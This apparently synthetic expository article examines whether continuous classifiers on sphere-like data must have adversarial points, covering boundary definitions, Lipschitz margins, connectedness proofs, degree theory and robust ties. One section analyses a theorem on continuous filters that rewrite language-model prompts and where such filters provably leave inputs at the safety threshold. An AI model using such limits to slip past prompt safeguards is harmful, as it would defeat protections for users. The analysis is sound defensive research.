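# Must continuous classifiers on sphere-like data have adversarial points at their decision boundaries?

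## What the question asks: continuous scores, discrete labels and data on a sphere

A classifier is a function that gives every input one label from a finite list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Most neural networks for classification compute a numerical score for each label, then output the label with the highest score. The scores vary continuously with the input, but nothing lies between "cat" and "dog", so the label has to jump somewhere.

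Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier gets them wrong. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers first demonstrated them on neural networks in 2013 and how stronger attacks then broke one defence after another. This history makes people suspect a mathematical obstacle, and topology seems to offer one. If the scores are continuous and the inputs form a connected shape such as a sphere, the regions with different labels must touch, and near where they touch a tiny change to the input changes the label. That argument is correct, but how much it has to do with adversarial examples depends on the meaning of a few words that different authors use differently.

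### Scores, labels, boundaries and ties

S^n is the n-dimensional unit sphere, the set of points at distance 1 from the origin in R^(n+1). S^1 is the circle and S^2 is the surface of an ordinary ball. With k labels, a *score function* maps each input to k real numbers, f_1 to f_k, and a classifier is *continuous* if this map is continuous. The *label map* sends each input to the label with the highest score, and ties go to the label that comes first in the list. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, describe the same two stages, a continuous function followed by a step that leaves only discrete values. The *decision region* of a label is the set of inputs that receive it. A point belongs to the *decision boundary* if inputs with different labels lie arbitrarily close to it, and a *tie point* is an input at which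 two or more labels share the highest score.

Consider two labels, A and B, for points (x_1, x_2) = (cos θ, sin θ) on the circle. Let A's score be x_2 and B's score be 0. The upper half of the circle then gets label A and the lower half gets B. The boundary consists of two points, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and both are tie points.

Suppose a classifier on S^2 has three labels with scores x_1, x_2 and x_3, and gives each point the label with the highest score. This divides the sphere into three equal segments, like those of an orange, around the axis through (1, 1, 1). The boundary consists of three half circles that run from one end of the axis to the other, and all three labels tie at both ends.

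The decision boundary between two labels is easy to confuse with the set where their scores are equal. In this example, the scores x_1 and x_2 are equal on a full circle, but only half of that circle is decision boundary. At (0, 0, 1), labels 1 and 2 both score 0 while label 3 scores 1, so every nearby input gets label 3. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between labels i and j as the set where f_i = f_j, even where a third label scores higher than both, which makes (0, 0, 1) a boundary point. The difference probably matters little for the paper's measurements, because its search for boundary points looks for inputs that the network actually misclassifies.

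With continuous scores, every boundary point is a tie point. If one label had a strictly higher score than every other label at x, it would also have the highest score throughout some small neighbourhood of x, so no second label would occur nearby. But a tie point need not be a boundary point. For example, if label A has score x_1² and label B has score 0 on a sphere of any dimension, the two labels tie wherever x_1 = 0, which is a great circle on S^2. A's score is never below B's, so under the tie rule above every input gets label A and the boundary is empty.

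The boundary in this example depends on the tie rule. If ties went to B, the circle x_1 = 0 would be labeled B and would count as boundary, even though it has no width. Burfitt and colleagues use a label map that returns the set of all labels with the highest score. Taken literally, their definition also makes the circle a boundary, since {A, B} is a different value from {A}. The circle would not be a useful target for an attacker, but the example shows that a theorem about ties is not automatically a theorem about label changes.

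### Three claims inside one question

"Must a continuous classifier have adversarial points at its boundary?" can stand for at least three different claims.

The existence claim is that a continuous classifier using two or more labels on a connected space has a decision boundary. This is a theorem with a short proof, and it implies that some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. Turnbull and Čevora (2023), in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, base part of their argument on this fact. They also concede that it need not be a problem if the region of unstable inputs is small. This is a large concession because the title presents instability as unavoidable.

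The proximity claim is that many of the inputs that occur in the data lie near the boundary. Call an input *vulnerable* at distance ε if some input within ε of it has a different label. In the circle example, with data spread evenly and ε = 0.1 radians, each of the two boundary points makes an arc of length 0.2 vulnerable, and the two arcs together contain 6.4 per cent of the data. Suppose the data occupy only two arcs, one centred on the top of the circle and one on the bottom, each reaching 1 radian to either side. The boundary hasn't moved, but the nearest data point is now 0.57 radians from it, so none of the data are vulnerable at ε = 0.1. Whether the proximity claim holds therefore depends on the data as well as the classifier. It also depends on dimension, because concentration of measure sharply increases the vulnerable share on high-dimensional spheres.

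The error claim is that the label change near the boundary is a mistake. This claim requires a notion of the true label, and the literature varies most on this point. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the existing definitions by what they compare with the classifier's label at x', the altered version of an original input x. Under "prediction change", the label at x' must differ from the classifier's own label at x. Under "corrupted instance", it must differ from the true label of x. Under "error region", it must differ from the true label of x'. The three definitions agree if the classifier is right at x and small alterations never change the true label. The second condition is reasonable for a photograph of a panda with faint noise added, but it fails next to a true class boundary, which is the region the topological argument is about.

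Petersen and Zech (2025) give a stricter definition in their textbook, *Mathematical theory of deep learning*. They call x' an adversarial example only if it is close to x, both have the same true class, and the classifier is right at x and wrong at x'. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) also require the true label to stay the same, and note that the true labelling function therefore has no adversarial perturbations.

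The circle shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose the true label is A on the upper half and B on the lower half. One classifier matches the true labels exactly. Another has its boundary rotated by 0.1 radians, so it assigns label A for θ between 0.1 and π + 0.1.

| Definition | Exact classifier, θ from 0.01 to −0.01 | Rotated classifier, θ from 0.12 to 0.08 | Rotated classifier, θ from −0.01 to 0.01 |
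|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | yes | yes | no |
| Corrupted instance | yes | yes | no |
| Error region | no | yes | yes |
| Strict (same true label, right before, wrong after) | no | yes | no |

With the exact classifier, the label and the true class both change from A to B, so the label change is correct. Although 6.4 per cent of evenly spread data are vulnerable at 0.1 radians, this classifier has no adversarial examples in the strict sense at any distance, because its boundary coincides with the true class boundary. In the last column, the classifier's output stays at B while the true class changes to A, so an error occurs without any label change.

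The looser definitions are practical because nobody has labelled the altered inputs. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that the error-region version usually cannot be measured and adopts the corrupted-instance version. Burfitt and colleagues only require the prediction to change. Shafahi and colleagues count any input that a small step moves out of its own class, without checking the true label after the step. These definitions don't make the results wrong, but theorems that mention "adversarial examples" are often about vulnerable points.

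### Data that lie on a sphere and data that fill one

Shafahi and colleagues state that real images, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, lie in a cube rather than on a sphere. In practice, data lie on a sphere mostly because engineers divide each nonzero vector by its length, which gives a vector of length 1. They routinely do this to inputs or to embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses internally to represent an image or a sentence. Systems that compare embeddings by the angle between them ignore length anyway. Dividing by length is continuous for nonzero vectors, so the scores stay continuous.

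High-dimensional Gaussian vectors end up near a sphere without any such step. Take d independent coordinates, each from the standard normal distribution. The squared length is a sum of d squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). The fluctuations grow much more slowly than the mean. The length itself stays close to √d, with a spread of about 0.7 however large d becomes. For d = 10,000, a tail bound that Spokoiny (2023), in *Concentration of the squared norm of a high dimensional sub-gaussian vector*, takes from earlier work puts at least 99 per cent of draws between 97.6 and 102.4 in length. (This relies on many coordinates contributing. If a handful of them carry nearly all the variance, the sum effectively has only a handful of terms and its length varies a good deal.)

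The density of a standard Gaussian vector depends only on its length, so all directions are equally likely and the data spread over the whole sphere. Vectors scaled to unit length need not. A million photographs, each divided by its length, all lie on a sphere of very high dimension but may occupy only a small part of it. Burfitt and colleagues say that training data are usually assumed to come from a surface of much lower dimension than the input space.

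Two properties of the data describe the difference. The *support* is the part of the space where data can occur. The *density bound* of a class is the largest ratio of its probability density to the uniform density on the sphere. A class spread evenly over half the sphere has a density bound of 2. A class confined to a thousandth of the sphere has a density bound of at least 1,000, and one confined to a single great circle of S^2 has no finite bound because the circle has zero area.

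Filling matters for the error claim too. Petersen and Zech show that if the data exhaust all the meaningful inputs, a classifier that picks the most probable label at every possible data point has no adversarial examples. If the data leave gaps, it can have them, because the data don't determine its behaviour there. Their example uses data on a line segment, and it carries over to S^2. Let the true label be the sign of x_3 everywhere, let the data occupy only the great circle x_2 = 0, and let the classifier use the sign of 0.1·x_3 + x_2. On the data the second term vanishes, so the classifier is right wherever x_3 ≠ 0. But its boundary is a great circle that lies close to the data. From (0, 0, 1), the input farthest from the true boundary, a step of 0.1 radians in the direction of negative x_2 changes the classifier's label while x_3 stays close to 1. The same kind of step works from every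 other correctly labelled input, so a classifier with perfect accuracy has a strict adversarial example close to each of these inputs, always outside the support.

### Angular distance, steepness and Lipschitz constants

The natural distance between two points on a sphere is the angle between them in radians, so opposite points are π apart and perpendicular points are π/2 apart. A small perturbation at right angles to the input turns it by approximately the perturbation's Euclidean length divided by the input's length. Any component along the input changes only the input's length, and rescaling to the sphere removes that change. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If their root mean square is 0.5, the image has length 27.7, and a perpendicular perturbation of Euclidean length 0.5 turns it by about 0.018 radians, or one degree.

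Continuity alone sets no minimum on the angle an attacker needs. It guarantees that a small enough change to the input produces a small change in score, but "small enough" may be a billionth of a radian. In the earlier circle example, with score x_2 for A and 0 for B, we can change A's score at 1,000 evenly spaced spots, each a millionth of a radian wide, so that it crosses to the other side of zero and back within each spot. The scores are still continuous and the classifier is wrong on less than 0.02 per cent of the circle, but every input lies within about 0.003 radians of an error.

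Such a classifier has no limit on how steeply its score can change. A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if it changes by at most L per unit of distance. Near the top of the circle, the disturbed score has to fall from almost 1 to below 0 within half a millionth of a radian, so its Lipschitz constant is at least about two million. The undisturbed score x_2 has Lipschitz constant 1.

For two labels, let g be A's score minus B's. If g has Lipschitz constant L and |g(x)| = s, no input closer to x than s/L can have a different label, because g would have to change by at least s to reach zero. Petersen and Zech state this as a guarantee against adversarial examples. With many labels, s is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. If each score has Lipschitz constant L, the safe distance is s/(2L), because the highest score can fall while the runner-up rises. At the top of the undisturbed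 circle, s = 1 and L = 1, so the guarantee covers 1 radian, while the true distance to the boundary is π/2, or about 1.57 radians.

The guarantee depends on the ratio of s to L. Multiplying all scores by a million multiplies the Lipschitz constant by a million and changes no label, so a large constant by itself is no evidence of fragility. The ratio is hard to estimate for deep networks. Petersen and Zech give an upper bound on L, based on the size of a network's weights, that grows exponentially with the number of layers, but the scores may change far more slowly than this bound allows around any particular input. A classifier that uses two labels on a sphere still has a boundary even if its Lipschitz constant is small. The small constant only keeps that boundary away from inputs where one label leads by a wide margin.

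## Connectedness: why every classifier with two labels has a boundary

The existence claim needs only one property of the sphere, connectedness, which most other spaces of interest share. A set is *open* if, for each of its points, it also contains everything within some small distance of that point. A space is *connected* if it cannot be split into two non-empty, non-overlapping open sets. S^n is connected for every n ≥ 1, as are a line segment, a cube and all of R^n, but a space made up of two separate discs is not.

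### The proof

Nothing lies between two labels, so the natural convention puts any two different labels at distance 1 from each other. For a label map to be continuous under this convention, every input needs a small neighbourhood in which the label does not change at all. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, prove that a classifier on a cube achieves this only if it gives every input the same label. Their proof works on any connected space:

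1. Suppose the label map is continuous. Each input with label A then has a neighbourhood in which every input gets A, so A's decision region is open. The same goes for every other label.
2. Let U be A's region and V the union of all the other regions. Both are open, they do not overlap, and together they cover the space.
3. If the classifier uses A and at least one other label, U and V are both non-empty. They split the space in two, which is impossible if it is connected.

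A classifier that uses two labels is therefore discontinuous at some input x. This means that for every ε > 0, some input within ε of x has a different label from x. The same x works for every ε, but the neighbour with the other label usually has to change as ε shrinks.

The proof doesn't use the scores, so a boundary exists whether or not they are continuous. Continuity only adds that labels have tied scores at the boundary. The proof also doesn't depend on the sphere being round or on how many dimensions it has.

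On a sphere, a simple search can find differently labelled inputs as close together as one likes. It starts with two inputs that have different labels, joined by an arc of a great circle at most π long. The midpoint's label differs from that of at least one end, so the search can keep a half of the arc whose ends have different labels, then repeat the step. After 20 halvings the ends are at most π/2^20 apart, or about three millionths of a radian. An attacker who can query the classifier can run this search, but the place where it finds the boundary may be far from both starting points and from any input that occurs in practice.

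Zhou and colleagues also show that continuity can be restored by letting a classifier return a set of labels. For example, suppose a classifier on the interval from −1 to 1 gives one label to x ≤ 0 and another to x > 0. A stable version returns both labels at x = 0 and a single label everywhere else, so that at each point, small enough perturbations never add a label. They prove that any stable version of a classifier with two or more labels must return more than one label somewhere. The tightest stable version does so only on the decision boundary, which typically has zero volume, so almost all inputs still get a single label. However, no single perturbation size is safe at every point. At x = 0.001 the answer is a single label, and a step of 0.001 can still change it.

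### How much of the sphere the proof puts at risk

Suppose a classifier on S^2 gives label B inside a cap of angular radius 0.01 around the north pole and label A everywhere else. The inputs within 0.1 of the boundary fill a cap of radius 0.11. Since a cap of radius r covers (1 − cos r)/2 of the sphere, this is about 0.3 per cent of it. If B covers the whole northern hemisphere instead, the boundary is the equator, and the inputs within 0.1 of it form a band that covers about 10 per cent of the sphere. The connectedness proof shows that both classifiers have a boundary, but not how much of the sphere lies near it.

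It does give a minimum, though a weak one. Let p be a boundary point. Inputs with at least two different labels lie arbitrarily close to p, so any input less than ε from p has a differently labelled input within ε. Every classifier that uses two labels therefore makes at least one cap of radius ε vulnerable. On S^2 with ε = 0.1 that cap is 0.25 per cent of the sphere, and a classifier can get as close to this figure as it likes by shrinking B's region towards a point. On S^100 the same minimum is below one part in 10^100. (Large regions behave very differently in high dimension, but that is a matter of volume rather than connectedness.)

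A topological standard of safety is also easy to meet. Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, treat a classification as robust at a point if it holds throughout some open neighbourhood of it. They note that an earlier logic built on ordinary Euclidean neighbourhoods counted too many models as robust. This happens because every input off the boundary passes the test, even one a billionth of a radian away. On section 1's circle with 1,000 tiny spots of error, all but about 2,000 individual points count as robust, although every input lies close to a mistake.

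### Formal and computational instability

Turnbull and Čevora distinguish two kinds of instability. *Formal* instability means that for every ε there are two inputs within ε of each other with different labels. *Computational* instability is similar, but ε must exceed some minimum resolution, so that only perceptible changes count. Connectedness implies formal instability, so some pair also differs in label within any larger ε. But in practice the concern is whether a randomly chosen input is likely to be unstable, and the small cap shows that it need not be.

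The theorem requires a connected space, which is the condition the paper's appendix uses. The main text instead states it for compact spaces, which in R^n are the closed and bounded sets. Compactness is not enough, because two separate discs, edges included, form a compact set, and a classifier can label one disc A and the other B without any boundary.

Turnbull and Čevora also argue that the unstable share of images shrinks as resolution rises. An image with d pixel values has at most on the order of d² shifted, rotated and reflected copies that should keep its label. A ball of radius ε in d dimensions has volume π^(d/2)·ε^d/Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. This volume falls so quickly as d grows that even the total volume of d² such balls tends to zero.

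The calculation is fine for d² balls, but a decision boundary is a surface, and covering one takes far more than d² balls. They acknowledge that the boundary has more than one point but still apply the same ratio to all of it. For example, a classifier on the cube of images with pixel values between 0 and 1 could label each image by whether its first pixel exceeds 1/2. The images within ε of the boundary would then make up a fraction 2ε of the cube's volume at every resolution. So the argument doesn't support their advice to use higher resolution as a protection.

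One of their illustrations has speckled regions, probably caused by rounding error in the computer's arithmetic, where points with different labels seem to be mixed at every scale instead of meeting at a thin boundary. Each position in the unit square is labeled by the nearest of four fixed points on the line x_1 + x_2 = 1, with x_1 equal to 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. Distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the two coordinates. For any position with x_1 ≥ 2/3 and x_2 ≥ 3/4, the distance to each of the four points is exactly x_1 + x_2 − 1, so all four labels tie throughout that corner. A fixed tie rule would give the entire corner one label if the distances were computed exactly.

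Continuous scores with a fixed tie rule cannot mix labels in this way. If inputs labelled A and inputs labelled B both came arbitrarily close to every point of some open region, then by continuity A's and B's scores would tie for highest throughout the region. The tie rule would always rank the same one of the two labels above the other, so the lower-ranked label would not occur there.

### Inputs that an observer cannot tell apart

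People cannot perceive differences below a certain limit, so an attacker can go unnoticed without making the change arbitrarily small. In *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, Kamberov builds a theory on that limit instead of on distance. Two inputs are *indiscriminable* if the observer cannot tell, at a given time, that they are distinct, and they are then *Doppelgängers* of each other. If a classifier gives them different labels, they are *adversarial Doppelgängers*.

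Two inputs that both look the same as a third may look different from each other. By Weber's law, a rule of thumb from the psychology of perception, people notice a difference between two intensities only if their ratio is large enough. Suppose the ratio has to reach 1.02. An observer then cannot tell 100 from 101.5, or 101.5 from 103, but can tell 100 from 103. A series of unnoticeable steps can connect any two intensities, and 233 steps are enough to get from 1 to 100. If a classifier labels the first intensity "dim" and the last "bright", the label must change at one or more of those steps, and the inputs before and after such a step are adversarial Doppelgängers.

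Kamberov's general result puts two inputs in the same group if a finite chain of Doppelgängers connects them. If there are at least as many groups as labels, a classifier can use every label and have no adversarial Doppelgängers by giving each group a single label. If there are more labels than groups, every classifier that uses all its labels divides at least one group, and a chain inside that group crosses from one label to another. Under Weber's law all intensities form one group, so every classifier that uses two labels has adversarial Doppelgängers, however it is trained.

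This is the connectedness argument again, with steps of a fixed size. If inputs less than 0.1 radians apart on a sphere count as indiscriminable, chains of such steps link every pair of points, so there is only one group. The two arcs from the circle example in section 1 are 1.14 radians apart, so if they are the only inputs, there are two groups. A classifier that gives each arc its own label is then safe, because no two indiscriminable inputs get different labels.

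Kamberov concludes that a task with too few groups is not well defined, which seems right for "dim" and "bright". But then it is hard to call the label change an error, because any "true" labelling that used both words would also have to switch between two intensities that nobody can tell apart. The theorem also guarantees very little about how common adversarial pairs are. Every label occurs in at least one pair, but all the pairs may involve intensities close to a single threshold.

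### A filter that leaves safe inputs alone

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) applies connectedness to filters that rewrite a language model's text inputs, called prompts, before the model receives them. The inputs form a connected space X with a continuous score f and a threshold τ. (X must also be Hausdorff, meaning that any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap, as is true in every space with a distance.) Inputs with f(x) < τ are safe, inputs with f(x) > τ are unsafe, and both kinds exist. The filter is a continuous map D from X to itself, with D(x) = x for every safe x. Under these assumptions, some point z has f(z) = τ and D(z) = z, so the filter passes an input exactly at the threshold without altering it.

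The safe set is open because f is continuous. The space is connected, and the safe set is neither empty nor the whole space, so its complement is not open. Some point z outside the safe set therefore has safe points arbitrarily close to it. Since f is continuous and below τ at those points, f(z) is at most τ, and because z is not safe, f(z) must equal τ. D is also continuous and leaves the safe points near z unchanged, so it leaves z unchanged too.

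It follows that no continuous filter can leave every safe input unchanged and also bring every score strictly below τ. Without the word "strictly", this claim would be false. For example, let X be S^2 with score x_3 and threshold τ = 0, and let the filter fold the northern hemisphere onto the southern one by replacing x_3 with −|x_3|. This filter is continuous, leaves every safe input unchanged, and makes every unsafe input safe. Only inputs on the equator, which has zero area, remain at the threshold.

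The requirement that safe inputs pass through the filter unchanged matters just as much. Bhatt and colleagues relax it in two ways and claim that the impossibility survives both. In the first, the filter may rewrite a safe input as long as its score stays the same. Some threshold input then still ends up with score τ, so the claim holds. In the second, the filter may change a safe input's score by up to ε, and the theorem guarantees only that some threshold input scores at least τ − ε after filtering. A filter can meet this condition and still make every output safe. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, let f(x) = x and τ = 0.5, and let the filter replace x with the smaller of x and 0.49. It changes no safe score by more than 0.01, and every output scores at most 0.49.

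If f and D have Lipschitz constants L and K, an input at distance r from z ends up with a score within LKr of the threshold. This limits how far below τ the filter can push the scores of inputs near z, but all of those inputs can still end up on the safe side, as they do under the fold. Bhatt and colleagues also prove that the set of inputs with scores from slightly below τ up to τ has positive volume. Except for inputs scoring exactly τ, though, these are safe inputs that the filter was supposed to leave alone.

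Bhatt and colleagues need a further assumption about steepness to show that some inputs stay above the threshold. Let ℓ be the most that the filter changes the score per unit of distance it moves an input. An input at distance r from z moves by at most (K + 1)r, because D fixes z and stretches distances by at most K. Its score therefore falls by at most ℓ(K + 1)r. If the score exceeds τ by more than that, the input remains unsafe after filtering. If one such input exists, then there is a region of them with positive volume.

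The condition holds for filters that move inputs in directions that lower the score slowly. Suppose the score on the plane is 0.1·x_1 + x_2, the threshold is 0, and the filter lowers x_1 by the amount of any excess over the threshold. This removes only a tenth of each unsafe input's excess. Since ℓ = 0.1 and K is about 1.6, the filter's budget is about 0.26 per unit of distance from z, while the score rises at about 1 in its steepest direction. If a filter instead moves inputs in the direction of steepest descent, ℓ can equal L and no input can meet the condition, as Bhatt and colleagues note. The steepness theorem is thus about filters that reduce the score inefficiently. It does not show that every continuous filter leaves some input above the threshold, and the fold is a counterexample to that stronger claim.

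The theorem does not cover discontinuous filters. For example, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5 on the interval from 0 to 1, a filter can leave every x < 0.5 unchanged and send every other x to 0. Bhatt and colleagues give this example and list hard blocklists among the defences their results do not cover.

Prompts do not fit the connected space either. They are finite strings of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, and one string cannot change gradually into another. If each string is its own neighbourhood, every map on strings is continuous, so a continuous filter can replace all unsafe strings with one safe string and leave the safe ones unchanged. Bhatt and colleagues respond by extending a finite set of observed scores to a continuous function on a connected space, where their theorem applies. But the threshold point given by the theorem may not correspond to any string.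 They also prove that, on a finite set, a filter that leaves every safe input unchanged and makes every unsafe one safe must send two different inputs to the same output. This result applies to real prompts, but such merging is hardly a defect in a filter meant to replace harmful requests, and Bhatt and colleagues accept that this is how the filter works.

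## Degree theory: ties between labels that small changes to the classifier cannot remove

Connectedness guarantees that two labels meet somewhere, but not that three labels meet at one point. Suppose labels 1, 2 and 3 have the scores x_3, 1/2 and −x_3 on S^2. Then label 1 covers a cap around the north pole, label 3 a cap around the south pole, and label 2 the band between them, so no input is close to all three regions. With the scores x_1, x_2 and x_3 from section 1, however, all three labels meet at both ends of the axis x_1 = x_2 = x_3. Degree theory explains which arrangements of labels force such a meeting, and how much the scores have to change to remove it.

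### Winding numbers and degree

When a point travels once around a closed plane loop that does not pass through the origin, its direction from the origin ends where it began, so the direction has made a whole number of full turns. This number is the *winding number* of the loop, with counter-clockwise turns counted as positive and clockwise turns as negative. A loop that lies entirely to one side of the origin has winding number 0.

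A continuous deformation cannot change a loop's winding number unless the loop passes through the origin. While the loop avoids the origin, its winding number varies continuously, and a whole number that varies continuously must stay the same.

Let F be a continuous map from a disc to the plane that is nowhere zero on the rim. If F maps the rim to a loop with a non-zero winding number around the origin, then F is zero somewhere inside the disc. If it were not, we could shrink the rim to the centre through smaller circles, and their images would never pass through the origin, so the winding number would stay the same. But F would map the smallest circles to loops close to its value at the centre, which is not the origin, so these loops would have winding number zero.

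*Degree* extends the winding number to continuous maps from S^n to itself. The degree of a smooth map f is a sum over the inputs that f sends to a point y, where y is chosen so that f is invertible near each of them. There are finitely many such inputs, and each counts +1 if f preserves orientation there and −1 if f reverses it. *Brouwer degree, domination of manifolds, and groups presentable by products* (2016) states that the sum is the same for every such y and for every smooth map into which f can be deformed. A map that is only continuous has the degree of a smooth map close to it. The identity has degree 1, a constant map has degree 0 and a reflection has degree −1. *On Some Applications of Group Representation Theory to Algebraic Problems* (2017) defines the degree of a never-zero map from S^n to R^(n+1) as the degree of the map to S^n obtained by dividing each value by its length.

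The signs are essential because the plain count of solutions can change when the equation changes slightly. For example, x² = c has two solutions when c is positive and none when c is negative. The signed count is zero in both cases, because for positive c, x² is falling at one solution and rising at the other, so the two cancel. *An introduction to topological degree in Euclidean spaces* (2023) also distinguishes the "algebraic count" of solutions, which is stable, from the absolute count, which is not.

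### Three labels around a loop

Suppose a classifier has three labels with continuous scores f_1, f_2 and f_3. A loop of inputs bounds a disc, and going once around the loop means crossing an arc with label 1, then one with label 2, then one with label 3. The three scores are not all equal at any point of the loop. The disc must then contain a point where they are:

1. Subtract the mean of the three scores from each, which leaves centred scores g_1, g_2 and g_3 that add up to zero. Only two of them can vary freely, so they describe a point in a plane. To draw it, let v_1, v_2 and v_3 be arrows of length 1 at 0°, 120° and 240°, and let F = g_1·v_1 + g_2·v_2 + g_3·v_3. In coordinates, F = (3g_1/2, √3(g_2 − g_3)/2). This is zero only if all three original scores are equal.
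2. The component of F along v_i is 3g_i/2. Label i therefore has the highest score exactly when F points within 60° of v_i.
3. Where label 3 gives way to label 1, these two labels tie above label 2, so F points at 300°, halfway between v_3 and v_1. Along the arc with label 1, F stays within 60° of v_1, and it ends at 60°, where labels 1 and 2 tie. However much it wobbles on the way, its net turn is 120°.
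4. The other two arcs add 120° each. The total is one full turn, so the winding number is 1, or −1 for someone who goes around the loop the other way. F is therefore zero somewhere in the disc.

All three labels can occur on the loop without forcing a point in the disc where they meet. In *KKM type theorems with boundary conditions* (2015), Musin finds the winding number when labels recur by counting the steps from 1 to 2 around the loop and subtracting the steps from 2 to 1. A loop with the labels 1, 2, 1, 3 has one step in each direction, so its winding number is 0. Label 1 can then run across the disc as a band that separates labels 2 and 3. In *Homotopy invariants of covers and KKM type lemmas* (2015), Musin proves that whenever the winding number is zero, some cover of the disc matches the loop and has no point common to all three labels.

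His count also works without scores. If the disc is divided into small triangles, every corner has one of three labels, and the labels on the rim have winding number w, then at least |w| triangles have three different labels at their corners. Finer and finer divisions give smaller and smaller triangles of this kind, which accumulate at some point of the disc. All three labels occur arbitrarily close to that point, so it belongs to the decision boundary. A tie in the scores would not guarantee this, because the tie between x_1² and 0 in section 1 produced no label change.

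Some three labels must still meet when a fourth label is added inside the disc, though they may not be 1, 2 and 3. If label 4 has the highest score in the middle of the disc, the other three may tie only at a point where label 4 scores higher. But counting 4 as 3 leaves the labels on the loop unchanged, so labels 1 and 2 must meet either 3 or 4 somewhere. Musin shows that if m labels appear in order around the loop, once each, at least m − 2 of the small triangles have three different labels, though these triangles may all lie close to one point.

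For degree to force k labels to meet at a single point, the centred scores must have non-zero degree on a sphere of dimension k − 2, which is the counterpart of the loop. For a classifier with 1,000 labels, that sphere has 998 dimensions, and ordinary training does not guarantee that the scores have non-zero degree on any such sphere.

### On a whole sphere the signs cancel

A loop on S^2 bounds a disc on each side, so the argument applies twice and gives two triple ties with opposite signs. For example, with the scores x_1, x_2 and x_3, the labels 1, 2, 3 run counter-clockwise around the tie at (1, 1, 1)/√3 and clockwise around the tie at −(1, 1, 1)/√3, when each is viewed from outside the sphere.

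The signed count of zeros is zero for every continuous map F from S^n to R^n whose zeros are *regular*, meaning that F is smooth and invertible in a small neighbourhood of each. If we add a constant vector to F and let it grow until it is longer than any value of F, no zeros remain. As the vector grows, zeros can move, and groups of zeros whose signs add up to zero can appear or vanish, but a single zero cannot leave because the sphere has no edge. The signed count must therefore have been zero from the start. This result doesn't depend on the sphere's round shape. *Propagation of boundary CR foliations and Morera type theorems for manifolds* has a lemma with the same conclusion for maps from a torus to the plane.

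With n + 1 labels on S^n, the centred scores are such a map. The sphere alone therefore does not force all the labels to tie, and in the example with two caps and a band they never do. Guaranteeing a tie between all of them requires a further condition, such as the order of labels around a loop or the symmetry between opposite inputs that the Borsuk-Ulam theorem uses.

A version of this result for labels alone comes with a search method. *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (De Loera, Goaoc and colleagues, 2017) compares it to walking through the rooms of a house. The rooms are triangles that S^2 has been divided into, with one of three labels at each corner, and the doors are the edges whose ends have labels 1 and 2. A triangle with all three labels has one door, and any other triangle has two or none. Someone who starts in a triangle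 with all three labels and keeps walking through new doors can only stop in another triangle with all three. These triangles therefore come in pairs, and the walk from one to its partner uses only the classifier's labels. The walk may be long if the triangles are small.

On spheres of higher dimension, triple ties form larger sets instead of isolated points. A loop on S^100 bounds many discs, and each must contain a triple tie. In *Persistence of Zero Sets* (2015), Franek and Krčál note that the regular zeros of a map from an m-dimensional space to R^n form a set of dimension m − n. Three centred scores give n = 2, so triple ties on S^100 typically form a set of dimension 98, while the boundary between two labels has dimension 99.

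### How much the scores must change to remove a tie

Suppose further training changes each of the three scores by at most δ at every input. Let the *spread* at an input be the highest of the three scores minus the lowest. These changes cannot make all three scores equal at an input where the spread is more than 2δ. If the spread exceeds 2δ all around the loop, the scores can move in a straight line from their old values to their new ones without ever reaching a triple tie on the loop. The winding number therefore stays the same, and the disc still contains a triple tie. This argument needs the bound of δ only on the loop, so the scores inside the disc can change by any amount, as long as they stay continuous.

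For the scores x_1, x_2 and x_3, the loop can be the great circle halfway between the two triple ties, where x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 0. The smallest spread on this circle is √1.5, or about 1.22, at points such as (2, −1, −1)/√6. So any change of less than 0.61 per score leaves a triple tie in each hemisphere.

This limit is exact. If we raise label 1's score by a everywhere and lower the other two by a, the triple ties move to the points where x_1 + 2a = x_2 = x_3. At a = 0.3, each tie has moved 0.51 radians from its end of the axis, and the two are closer together. At a ≈ 0.61 they meet at (−2, 1, 1)/√6 and cancel, and for any larger a there is no triple tie.

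A continuous map f from a compact space to R^n has an *α-robust* zero if every continuous map that differs from f by at most α at each point also has a zero. In *Robust Satisfiability of Systems of Equations*, Franek and Krčál (2014) prove that f has an α-robust zero exactly when its values on the set where |f| = α have no continuous extension to the set where |f| ≤ α that avoids zero. If n = 2 and the set where |f| ≤ α is a disc whose rim is the set where |f| = α, this means that the winding number of f on the rim is not zero.

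The criterion guarantees that a zero exists but doesn't determine where it is. Franek and Krčál describe one or more connected regions that each still contain a zero after any allowed change to the map. But for any point in such a region, some allowed change puts a zero there. Allowed changes can therefore easily move a tie that none of them can remove, as the shift of 0.51 radians showed.

They also ask whether a computer can check robustness for piecewise linear maps, the kind of function many neural networks compute. An algorithm can check whether a tie between three labels (n = 2) is robust, whatever the dimension of the inputs. For a tie between four labels (n = 3), no algorithm works for every input space once the inputs have four dimensions. The proof uses spaces with complicated shapes, and they leave the question open for simple boxes.

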